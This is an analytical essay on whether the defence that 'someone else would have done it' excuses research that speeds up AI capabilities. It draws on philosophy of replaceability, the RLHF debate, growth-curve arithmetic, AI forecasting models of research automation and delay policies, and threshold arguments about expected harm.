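# Why a small speedup in AI research can matter even if someone else would have done the work

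## The replaceability defence, and the questions it leaves open

The replaceability defence is the claim that an act does little or no harm because someone else would soon have done the same thing. People use it to defend jobs in finance or the oil industry, and it is also a common defence of research that might make artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable. Many people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep such systems from causing serious harm, think the systems' abilities are growing faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them. If they are right, even a useful advance has a downside, because it leaves less time to learn how to control more capable systems. But a good deal of safety research also makes AI systems work better, and researchers who do such work often say that the advance was coming anyway.

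Critics answer that even if someone else would have done the work, they might have done it later, and a delay of a few weeks or months may change how things turn out. The disagreement is older than AI safety, and philosophers had worked through a fair amount of it before it reached the field.

### What "someone else would have done it" establishes

Written out, the defence runs like this:

1. Someone else would have done the work.
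2. So the outcome would have been the same.
3. So the act made no difference.

Even if another team would certainly have found a new training method, the timing and the way it was developed could have been different. The two teams might differ in whether they publish the method or keep it in-house, and in whether they build a clean version that others can extend or a patchwork that works for a single product. If any of these differences affects the outcome, we can't conclude that the first team's work made no difference just because another team would have found the method.

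A little notation helps. Write V(t, m) for how well things go if a result arrives at time t in manner m. With the researcher, the result arrives at t₁ in manner m₁, and without the researcher it arrives at t₂ in manner m₂. The difference the researcher makes is

V(t₁, m₁) − V(t₂, m₂).

"Someone else would have done it" establishes only that t₂ exists, meaning that the result arrives eventually. The difference is zero only if the result would have arrived on the same date and in the same way, if any mismatch doesn't affect the value, or if the effects of the different date and manner happen to cancel.

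The gap t₂ − t₁ is the replacement delay, the time between a person's result and the date on which someone else would have produced it. It is also how much the person sped up that result, though later events may not move forward by the same amount. When a worker turns down an ordinary job, the employer can hire another applicant the same morning. In research the delay is rarely zero, because the other person has to arrive at the idea independently. People who use the defence usually grant that there is a delay without noticing, since they say that someone else would *soon* have done the work.

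The version of the defence worth taking seriously accepts that the act made some difference but holds that the difference was small, because the delay would have been short, the replacement would have worked in much the same way, and little depended on a few weeks.

### George the chemist

The best-known philosophical case of this kind comes from Bernard Williams's 1973 attack on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MacAskill (2013) retells it in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. George, a chemist, opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, someone far more zealous will take the job and develop the weapons further than he would have. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would go against his deepest commitments.

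George's choice doesn't affect whether the weapons work gets done, but it does affect when the work produces results. Suppose a result would take George four years and his eager rival two. By refusing the job, George would bring the weapon forward by two years. His replacement delay is therefore negative, and someone who cared only about delaying the weapon would tell him to take the job and work slowly.

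The replaceability defence also leaves open whether it matters who does the work, and how. Williams's objection concerns this question and doesn't depend on when the work is finished. Even if George and his rival would have finished at the same time, it would still matter to George that he had done the work himself. A utilitarian can call that squeamishness, but would need an argument beyond the fact that George is replaceable.

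An AI researcher who reaches a result first is in the opposite position to George on timing. The researcher's replacement is slower, more or less by definition, so stepping aside would have delayed the result. George's case gives some support to a cautious person who takes a post at an AI company expecting to be more careful than whoever would otherwise have held it, but not to a researcher who has just published a new method ahead of everyone else.

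### Career advice, and a correction

Williams wanted to show that replaceability doesn't settle what George should do. Forty years later, MacAskill used replaceability to argue about how altruistic graduates should choose careers. His example is Sophie, who could work for a charity in the developing world and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie doesn't take this one, somebody slightly less efficient will, and will save perhaps nine. Sophie therefore saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. If she instead takes a lucrative job and gives most of the money away, nearly all the good her donations do would not have happened without her, because hardly anyone who might have had that job in her place would have done the same.

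MacAskill counts lives saved per week, but a difference in rate also changes when a given total is reached. At ten a week, Sophie saves 520 lives in a year. Her replacement reaches that total almost six weeks later, which does little for someone whose treatment would have fallen in those six weeks.

MacAskill then applies the argument to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Someone else would have taken the job, so she makes people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than it would have with her replacement. That seems unlikely, and her donations do good that would not otherwise have happened. He concludes that such a career can be ethically better than a harmless one that pays less. He excludes hit men and child traffickers from the argument. He also accepts that a financial trader in Sophie's position would change *which* people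 suffer, since no two traders make the same trades. This makes the trader's case harder to defend than the engineer's, he says.

The easy cases depend on the condition that the person does no more harm than the replacement would have done. MacAskill's real-life example, Oskar Schindler, clearly meets it. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. If the harm in capabilities research comes from its speed, a gifted AI researcher could meet the condition only by working no faster than the replacement, but AI companies hire people they expect to be faster than the next candidate. The petrochemical example obscures this problem because MacAskill measures the harm there by the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted, so the timing of the emissions hardly matters.

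*‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* is a 2015 correction by 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill helped to found. Replaceability was one of the organisation's early ideas, and it had seen people misuse the idea in two opposite ways. Some took harmful jobs and dismissed the harm because someone else would have done it. Others turned down valuable jobs at good charities because someone else would do those too. The argument shows only that a person's true impact is less than it looks, not how much less. If the true impact is half as large, a job that looks very harmful still does a lot of harm.

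80,000 Hours gave several reasons for thinking that the discount is often smaller than people assume. The employer may find nobody else at that salary. The person who gets the offer is usually the best candidate, sometimes by a wide margin. And the runner-up goes to work somewhere else. This last point is a bigger problem for the defence in AI than it was for careers in general. Even if a rival lab would have found the same method on the same day, its researchers can now work on the next problem, so the field has gained their labour.

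The correction also gives an example in which only the timing differs. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim just beforehand. The victim would certainly have been shot seconds later, but most moral theories that look beyond consequences still condemn the act. A consequentialist might object very little to the loss of those seconds, though 80,000 Hours pointed out that harmful work can also damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same. The organisation admitted that it had sometimes presented "a misleadingly simple view of replaceability", partly in defence of potentially harmful jobs, and apologised.

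### The dispute over RLHF

People in AI safety came to debate the defence largely because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The survey *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* described it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models. RLHF is both a safety method and a commercial one because it points a system towards what people want. A model trained on feedback will usually at least try to follow instructions, while one that has only learned to continue text needs careful prompting before it does anything helpful.

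Much the same is true of scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise models whose work they cannot easily check. Researchers might give the human judge an AI assistant, or have two models argue against each other while the judge decides who is right. If such methods work, they could expose a model that gives false answers nobody would otherwise catch. They would also produce models that answer hard questions more accurately, which customers will pay for.

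Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and left at the start of 2021. He had already contributed to the older debate with an essay called *Replaceability* (2013). In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he answered the charge that his work had hastened dangerous AI. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) made three separate claims. First, other techniques, such as training a model to imitate good examples, worked nearly as well, so RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at that point. Second, RLHF was becoming more important with time, but it was also becoming "increasingly overdetermined" that people would have done it, meaning that there were more than enough reasons for somebody to do so. Third, he expected the capabilities progress that comes out of safety work to be a small part of the total, because safety researchers are a small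 fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, and because extra people working on the same problem at the same time add less and less.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, tried to check the claim about replacement in the comments under Christiano's post. He wrote that in the year and a half or so between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which he set aside because so many of its staff had come from the same group at OpenAI. Christiano replied that he believed the ChatGPT team was led by John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who would "pretty obviously" have done this or something equally good. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also had safety motives and might have held back if Christiano had argued for it. He wanted to see an RLHF team that Christiano had not influenced.

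That seems like the right kind of evidence to ask for, but the absence of such a team by late 2022 is weaker evidence than Habryka needed. Christiano claimed that companies would adopt RLHF once it was profitable, and before ChatGPT few of them had much reason to think it would be.

A rough natural experiment came within weeks, when Microsoft released a chatbot known as Sydney. It behaved so erratically that Habryka called it "economically unviable". The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best technique was a poor substitute, and RLHF had mattered a great deal. Another participant thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Habryka granted this was plausible. Because the case rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained the model, it is weak evidence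 for either side.

The sharpest published reply was *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which the AI safety company Conjecture released in February 2023. It was addressed to people who see a risk above 10 per cent that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) ends in catastrophe. Conjecture disputed the assumption that every good idea in the field is about to occur to someone else, since an idea that seems obvious to one person may be obvious to hardly anyone else. It argued that markets become efficient only when many informed people compete in them, and that before ChatGPT there were few researchers at the cutting edge and little commercial pressure on them.

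Conjecture's best example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means having a model write out its reasoning step by step. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it became widely known, after which labs began to train their models to reason that way. If that history is right, the idea took years to spread even though trying it required no special equipment. This is a single case, though, and it shows that an idea can spread slowly, which is not quite the same as showing that nobody else would have thought of it.

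Conjecture also held that taking small steps slightly earlier can have large effects later, which it illustrated with a growth curve. It added that the small accelerations would add up if every safety researcher reasoned as Christiano did. It wanted a higher standard of proof for any argument for advancing capabilities, because people can gain money and prestige by finding such arguments, and a single group can act on one without anyone else's consent.

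Neither side much disputed that someone else would have developed RLHF. Conjecture allowed that it, or something like it, would perhaps have come along eventually, and Christiano wrote that it was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". They disagreed about how much later it would have been, and how much that delay mattered.

Christiano made the same point himself when another commenter argued that his work on RLHF was either neutral on balance or harmful. If people would have developed RLHF regardless, the work was neutral, and if they wouldn't have, it was harmful because it advanced capabilities. Christiano rejected both claims. "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters," he answered, adding that this is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering. He pointed out that by the commenter's logic, scaling up language models would be neutral too.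 One has to weigh the harmful effects against the good ones.

The best-known user of the replaceability defence in AI safety rejects its conclusion that the act makes no difference. He more or less had to, because his own case for RLHF depends on the value of doing the work early so that research on harder problems could start sooner. If a head start of a few months matters for safety, a head start of the same length should also matter for capabilities.

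Let d be the replacement delay in weeks, b the benefit of having the technique one week earlier and c the harm. If b and c stay constant from week to week, the net effect is d × (b − c). A shorter delay makes this effect smaller but can't turn a harmful act into a good one. That requires different delays for the safety and capability gains. If the safety gains would otherwise have taken d_s weeks and the capability gains d_c weeks, the net effect is d_s × b − d_c × c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 1 and c is 2, but that companies would have built the commercial part within 10 weeks while the safety part would have waited 50. The net effect is then 50 − 20 = 30. Sophie's career in petrochemicals has the same structure, since the company can replace her as an engineer but nobody would replace her as a donor. The strongest form of the defence for a safety researcher seems to be that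 the dangerous part of the work was about to happen anyway, while the useful part was not.

RLHF probably doesn't fit that description. Most of the follow-up research that was supposed to justify an early start did not work well on models the size of GPT-3. Christiano had expected methods such as debate to become interesting on much smaller models, but by his own account he was off by about two orders of magnitude. He called this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact, because one could have waited until people did RLHF anyway.

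The delay before someone else would have done the work also varied by year. Before 2017, Christiano recalled, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. Someone who took up the idea then may have been years ahead of a replacement, but by 2022 the gap would have been much shorter. However, a week mattered less in the early years, he pointed out in a footnote, because so few people were working on the risks that losing a week interrupted little work. The short delays that favour the defence therefore tend to come when each week matters more.

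In the same footnote, which he added long afterwards, Christiano said he would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought it would be wrong to dismiss this as unimportant, because it is a large acceleration for one person to cause, but he still judged the work worthwhile.

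## How much of a speedup reaches the date that matters

Christiano's two guesses are consistent only if a few days gained by 2020 make powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. The gain could instead shrink, because other things also have to be ready, or grow, as Conjecture believed.

Pass-through is the share of a speedup in one piece of work that carries over to a later event. The later event that matters most in this debate is the arrival of a critical capability, a level of AI ability at which safety failures could become catastrophic or irreversible. If a method arrives ten weeks early and a critical capability arrives one week early as a result, the pass-through is 10 per cent. If the replacement delay is d and the pass-through is p, the critical date moves by p × d. Even a long replacement delay therefore barely moves the critical date when p is close to zero, while a short one moves it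 by the full length of the delay when p is 1.

### Conjecture's growth curve

Conjecture argued that progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until a line of research runs out. On its hypothetical graph of AI capabilities, a red line marks the deployment of the first "lethal" artificial general intelligence, which is also the deadline for making such systems safe. Conjecture said that because growth is exponential, a slight increase in progress now could bring catastrophe significantly closer.

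To test this, suppose capability C grows in proportion to itself, so that C(t) = C₀e^(gt), where g is the growth rate. At time zero somebody's work raises capability by a fraction x. From then on it follows

(1 + x) C₀e^(gt) = C₀e^(g(t + τ)), where τ = ln(1 + x) / g.

The gap in level between the two curves is x C₀e^(gt), which grows at the same rate as capability, but the gap in time is a constant τ. The raised curve is the old curve shifted left by τ, so it reaches the red line τ earlier whether the line is one year away or twenty.

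Suppose capability stands at 10 units and doubles every year, and a new method raises it to 11. Five years later, capability is 352 instead of 320, so the gap has grown from one unit to 32. But without the method, capability would reach 352 only 50 days later, the same delay as in reaching 11 at the start.

The result also holds when growth isn't exponential. Progress can slow down as an approach runs out, or speed up as better AI does better research, as long as its speed depends only on the level already reached. If dC/dt = f(C), the time it takes to get from the present level C₀ to a critical level C* is the integral of 1/f(C) between them. A gain that lifts the field from C₀ to C₁ removes only that part of the integral, so it saves the time the field would otherwise have needed to make the same gain.

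So exponential growth doesn't magnify a head start measured in days. Conjecture was right, though, that a step of a given absolute size saves more time early on, when progress is slow. One unit saves 50 days when capability is at 10, but only about five days when it is at 100.

A permanent rise in the growth rate would save more time the further away the event was. If a discovery made all later progress 1 per cent faster, an event ten years away would come about five weeks sooner, and an event twenty years away about ten weeks sooner. Conjecture needed a gap that widens like this. But the gap would keep widening only if nobody else ever made the discovery, because once everyone has it the growth rates are equal again.

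### What a 10 per cent gain is worth

To turn a gain into days we need to know how fast algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this by placing 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) on a single scale. They then assumed that a model's capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training it:

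capability = k × ln(compute) + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b rises as algorithms get better. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed to reach a given capability was falling roughly sixfold a year.

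Now suppose a new method makes training 10 per cent more efficient. At the sixfold rate, the field would have gained that much anyway in

ln 1.1 / ln 6 = 0.053 years, or about 19 days.

A tenth would be a lot for one team, because it is about a twentieth of what the whole field achieves in a year.

Developers also train with more compute each year. If compute grows fourfold a year while algorithms improve sixfold, the two together grow 24-fold, and the method's 10 per cent gain is worth ln 1.1 / ln 24 of a year, or about 11 days. The method still puts algorithms 19 days ahead of schedule, but it doesn't speed up the growth in compute, so a system reaches a given level only about 11 days earlier, a pass-through of a little under 60 per cent.

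The fourfold figure is a round number, but the answer can be checked without it. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, frontier capability has been rising by about 0.55 units a year from all causes. A 10 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.168 × ln 1.1, or 0.016 units, which the frontier gains in about 11 days. (The check isn't independent, since it uses the same k.) Progress on this scale has been close to a straight line, so the gap in level doesn't widen either, and how dramatic Conjecture's graph looks depends partly on what its vertical axis measures.

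The sixfold rate is very uncertain, and estimates from the three LLaMA families ran from no improvement at all to fiftyfold a year. The value of a speedup varies much less: with compute growing fourfold a year, a 10 per cent gain is worth about 25 days if algorithms aren't otherwise improving and about 7 days if they improve fiftyfold. The growth rate of compute matters even less. One forecasting model has compute growing by about 180 per cent a year, according to ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*. With algorithms improving sixfold, the gain would then be worth 12 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives reasons to expect slower growth, including that bigger projects take longer to get from first plans to a product. With no growth in compute at all, the gain would be worth 19 days.

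A more serious weakness is the assumption that algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test it, and they thought compute requirements might be falling faster for large training runs than for small ones. Some methods may well save more as models get larger. If a method saves a tenth today but makes training 30 per cent more efficient by the time of the critical system, it is worth about 30 days by then instead of 11. An early gain really would grow then, which seems to me a better argument for Conjecture's conclusion than the shape of the curve. The method would also be worth more to whoever found it second.

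### When someone else catches up

All these figures are calculated as if the gain were added to whatever everyone else finds, but according to the replaceability defence it isn't. Suppose another team would have found the same method ten weeks later. After ten weeks the field would have the method either way, so the 10 per cent would no longer be extra. If nobody built anything on the method during those ten weeks, and the critical date comes after them, the date doesn't move.

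The defence that someone else would have done the work is strongest here. It holds even if the other team would have finished a year later, as long as they would still have finished in time and nobody used that year for anything that lasts.

Any lasting gain comes from the work people did with the method before others would have had it. If the method speeds up the field's other research by a fraction r during the replacement delay d, the field ends up about r × d ahead, so the pass-through is roughly r. With invented numbers, a method that speeds up research by 5 per cent for ten weeks leaves the field half a week ahead. If the next step couldn't begin at all without the method, the field ends up the full ten weeks ahead.

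Whether time saved on one step brings forward the date that matters depends on which steps come in sequence and which run in parallel. Suppose a team finds a method on 1 March that others would have found on 1 June. A dangerous system needs the method, follow-on research that can start only once the method exists, and a data centre that is built in parallel with both and opens on 1 January.

If the follow-on research takes six months, it is finished by December at the latest, so the system has to wait for the data centre either way and the three months gained in March make no difference. If it takes eight months, it finishes in November with the early start and in February with the late one. The system then arrives in January, once the data centre is ready, instead of February, a gain of one month. If it takes ten months or more, the data centre no longer delays the system, which arrives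 the full three months early. The same discovery with the same replacement delay therefore has a pass-through of zero, a third or one in these three cases, depending on how long the follow-on research takes.

The spare time before the data centre opens is a buffer that absorbs small changes. Alternatives to a method have a similar effect. If Christiano was right that other techniques worked nearly as well as RLHF, people could have used one of those for most of the follow-on research, and even a long replacement delay would have held up very little.

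In Conjecture's history of chain-of-thought prompting, by contrast, the labs' training did follow the publicity. The date of publication can therefore matter more than the date of discovery, because until then only a small circle knows about the discovery and can build on it. Conjecture added that if people know of a capability earlier, they will build it into future models much earlier. That is plausible for a trick that changes what developers train for, but one that only makes the current model a little better may give them nothing to build into later models.

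### An early product and early transformative AI

Many claims about speedups start from a product's release date. If a company releases a chatbot three months earlier than it otherwise would have, that doesn't necessarily mean transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) will also come three months earlier.

A product's release date affects later progress only if some later step has to wait for the release. Had OpenAI held back ChatGPT for a few months, research and the building of larger models would have continued, because most of the work that led to stronger systems ran in parallel with the product. GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, would have been just as capable when it came out and just as useful to paying customers.

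Investment is the most obvious way the head start could have sped up later work, since ChatGPT's success drew a great deal of money into the field. The size of this effect depends on what investors were responding to. If they respond to how capable the best visible systems are, GPT-4 would have brought in much of the same money on its own date, and the earlier release mattered little. If a single event triggers the investment, companies then need a certain number of months to hire people, order chips and build data centres, so a release three months earlier starts all of that three months earlier. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

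Starting every later step three months early brings the end forward by three months. People who worry about such releases sometimes treat three months as a lower bound, because money, talent and demand for chips all build on one another. That seems wrong to me because, as with the growth curve, the same money and talent would have arrived three months later and built on one another in the same way. The end comes more than three months sooner only if some step also goes faster.

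Fixed schedules are an exception. Suppose a lab starts a large training run every 26 weeks. A two-week delay to a new method usually makes no difference, because the method is still ready in time for the next run. But if the delay makes it just miss a run, the lab has to wait half a year to include it in the next one. Labs can shorten the wait by adding some methods after the main training, as they do with RLHF, but they can't do that with a change to the model's architecture.

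### Faster research and scarce compute

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research, so a better model can help produce the next one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined what would happen if AI took over all of that research while the number of chips stayed the same. Each improvement would make the AI researchers better, but further improvements would get harder to find. Forethought compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the number of researchers had grown, and concluded that the feedback was probably strong enough to overcome these diminishing returns and keep progress accelerating.

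Such a feedback loop preserves a head start without lengthening it. The speed of progress still depends on the level that AI has reached, so a field that is ten days ahead when the loop begins stays ten days ahead. The difference in capability between the two histories on a given date does grow, because ten days near the end of an explosion contain far more progress than ten days at the start. That difference could matter a great deal in a race between two developers, but it doesn't change how early the critical date comes.

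Without the loop, a head start tends to shrink because the field keeps growing. A discovery that saves 1,000 researcher-weeks saves ten weeks if 100 people are working on the problem. Once 1,000 people are working on it, they can do the same amount of research in one week. If the field grows for reasons unrelated to the discovery, most of the ten weeks will be gone by the critical date. This is a good argument for discounting old speedups, though it is weaker if the new researchers are AI systems that the discovery helped bring about.

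Compute for experiments is another place where speedups get lost. Researchers have to test their ideas, and each test needs chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

In this model, a tool that doubles researchers' productivity multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, an increase of only about 46 per cent, because the extra ideas have to be tested on the same chips. A 10 per cent improvement in productivity raises the rate of progress by a little over 5 per cent.

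*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute an even larger role. It concerns the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The paper assumes that better algorithms come from experiments and that experiments need compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. On that view, an idea that arrives early mostly has to wait for compute, unless it reduces the amount that experiments need. But this assumption, which the paper acknowledges is contestable, rules out from the start the kind of explosion that Forethought describes.

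There is little direct evidence on how these forces balance. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) thought it plausible that automating research would speed up progress at least somewhat, but that scarce compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could reduce the effect. They proposed that companies start tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time and where compute goes, because the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, weren't enough to settle the question.

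### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most detailed attempt to put all this together. Its model, described in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), starts from the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. It then tracks the automation of coding and of "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. In the model, better AI speeds up research, while scarce compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slow it down. Data support only some of the model's inputs, and the forecasters set the rest by intuition.

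In December 2026 the group used the model to judge several ways of slowing AI down. For small changes, the arithmetic should be about the same for delays as for speedups. Anthropic had just postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the postponement, though he thought the model understated the delay slightly. If the same ratio holds for speedups, an engineer who helps a lab start pretraining a week early brings dangerous capabilities forward by about ten hours.

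The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. When the run starts, it can use what the researchers have learned in the meantime, so it should produce a better model than it would have earlier. The proposal in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids delaying training partly for this reason. Holding up a training run builds an overhang, which is unused potential in existing hardware or methods that could later produce a sudden jump in capability.

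A different kind of delay pushes back later milestones by much closer to its full length. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help develop the next ones, and Anthropic committed to trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimated the effect on two milestones. One is a "superhuman AI researcher", which is as good at AI research as the best people and can automate all of it. The other is an AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate nearly all white-collar work.

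If companies kept up a 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over research, the first of these would arrive about two weeks later and the expert-level AI about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the expert-level AI by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland called his assumptions for the longer wait generous, because he had it begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model. All these figures are medians of wide distributions.

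A two-week wait can cause a four-week delay because it recurs with each new model. During each wait, the company does its research with a slightly older model, so the next one arrives a little later and then has to wait as well. Each wait sets research back by less than its full length, since the older model is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model with a different end point, AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually everything. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They stressed how small these delays were compared with the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for.

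Restricting compute causes the largest delay. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the explosion in AI abilities by a year. The cut would be deep, from 64 per cent in the paper's illustrative allocation, and would immediately reduce the number of experiments. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds a cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and recommends combining the two if politics allows.

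People wondering whether their own work speeds things up can learn more from the differences between these estimates than from the estimates themselves. In the model, starting a training run early has very little effect. Getting each improved AI to researchers sooner has a much larger effect, and so does anything that lets a lab run more experiments. A method that makes experiments cheaper could therefore matter more than one that makes a finished product more polite, even if both arrive equally early.

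The model may be unreliable, since it had recently underestimated how much AI was speeding up progress. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by that date below 4 per cent. They now expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Tadepalli thought AI accounted for less than half of the acceleration, after allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic had good reason to buy once its researchers became more productive.

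The dates are also very sensitive to assumptions that nobody can check yet. In a variant of the model, ronbodkin assumed that AI would be slow to learn one part of research taste, judging whether a good experimental result reflects anything of real value. Expert-level AI then arrived in February 2029, compared with June 2027 when AI learned that skill as fast as the others. Changing this one assumption moved the date by 20 months, far more than a shift of two or three days.

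The delay estimates still have some value, because each one is the difference between two runs of the same forecasting model, so a mistake about the arrival date can largely cancel out. A mistake about how strongly AI speeds up research wouldn't cancel, because a waiting period causes delay by holding back that speedup. If METR is right and the speedup is stronger than the forecasters had assumed, giving researchers a better AI model two weeks early is probably worth more than one would estimate from older versions of the forecasting model.

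## Unknown thresholds: a small chance of making a large difference

Many of these estimates are a few days, or even hours. A critic of the replaceability defence can accept them and still object that a few hours might decide whether something else happens in time. This is very unlikely for any one speedup, but a small chance can matter when the stakes are large.

Philosophers developed this argument about voting and eating meat. In 1980, Peter Singer supposed that one new vegetarian in 10,000 makes the difference that saves 100,000 birds. Nobody knows who that person is, so each new vegetarian has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds. Singer ranked this equally with the certainty of saving ten. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes this passage and rejects it. In 1984, Derek Parfit reasoned similarly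 about voting.

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) gives the fullest version of this argument. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate after every 25 sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more chickens. A shopper who has no idea how many the shop has sold should expect to add 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken to the number that farms raise. Crate size doesn't matter, because a 1 in T chance of adding T chickens always averages out to one chicken. If a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the shopper enjoys the meal, as Kagan assumes, buying it does more harm than good on average.

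Kagan then corrects a detail that matters for replaceability. Suppose the shop sells 67 chickens in a day. The customer who bought the 50th triggered the second order, but if that customer had walked past, the next one would have triggered it instead, and the shop would still have ordered two crates. An individual purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is a multiple of 25, in which case any one of the day's customers could have prevented the last order by staying away. The chance of such a total is still 1 in 25.

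On a day with 67 sales, the 50th customer is replaceable. Without them, someone else would have triggered the order a few minutes later, which makes no difference to the chickens. The 50th customer matters only if the shop would have closed before another customer arrived. Similarly, if someone else was about to reach a dangerous level of AI, reaching it slightly sooner matters only if some cutoff, like the shop's closing time, falls between the two dates.

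In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky discusses the same difficulty for carbon emissions. She reports Budolfson's argument that if one car journey pushes emissions past a harmful level, everyone else's emissions would have done so a fraction of a second later. She thinks the best reply is that global emissions may one day peak. If the peak falls exactly at a harmful level, nobody else would have pushed emissions past that level, so a single journey can make the difference. She considers this coincidence highly unlikely but possible.

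### A safeguard with an unknown date

In AI, the equivalent of closing time could be a safeguard, such as a reliable way to detect sabotage by AI models or a law that requires companies to test for it. Suppose the safeguard is equally likely to take effect on any day in the next two years, and a dangerous capability is due on some date in the same period. The capability causes a disaster if it arrives before the safeguard and no harm if it arrives afterwards.

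Now suppose someone's work brings the capability forward by a week. This usually changes nothing, because the safeguard either would have been too late anyway or is still in time. The disaster happens because of the work only if the safeguard takes effect during the week between the new date and the old one. Two years contain 104 weeks, so the chance is 1 in 104. If the disaster would kill a million people, the work causes about 9,600 deaths in expectation.

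More generally, the expected harm is

(s / W) × H,

where s is the shift in the critical date, W is the length of the period in which the safeguard might arrive, and H is the harm if it arrives too late. The shift is whatever remains of a speedup after pass-through. For the engineer whose week's head start on pretraining shrinks to about ten hours, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,750 and the expected deaths to about 570.

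If someone else would have done the same work at the same time, s is zero and the size of H doesn't matter. Venkatesh (2023) makes this point in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* about George the chemist, whose decision has no expected effect on the weapons if another scientist is certain to do equivalent research. The threshold argument therefore applies only if the other person would have done the work later.

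The 1 in 104 also depends on the generous assumptions that both events fall in the same two years and that the safeguard would prevent all the harm. If there is only a one in five chance that the events fall so close together, and the safeguard would prevent half the harm, the expected harm is a tenth as large. The example also keeps the safeguard's date fixed, although work on safety may change it.

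### The average effect, and no more

When the location of a threshold is unknown, the expected effect of a small act is only the average effect of such acts. Thresholds therefore don't explain why a small speedup could be surprisingly dangerous, though people often cite them for this. Suppose the capability were due on the last day of the two years, after the safeguard. Bringing it forward by the full two years would put it ahead of the safeguard and cause the whole harm H. That averages H/104 for each of the 104 weeks, which is exactly the expected harm of a single week's speedup.

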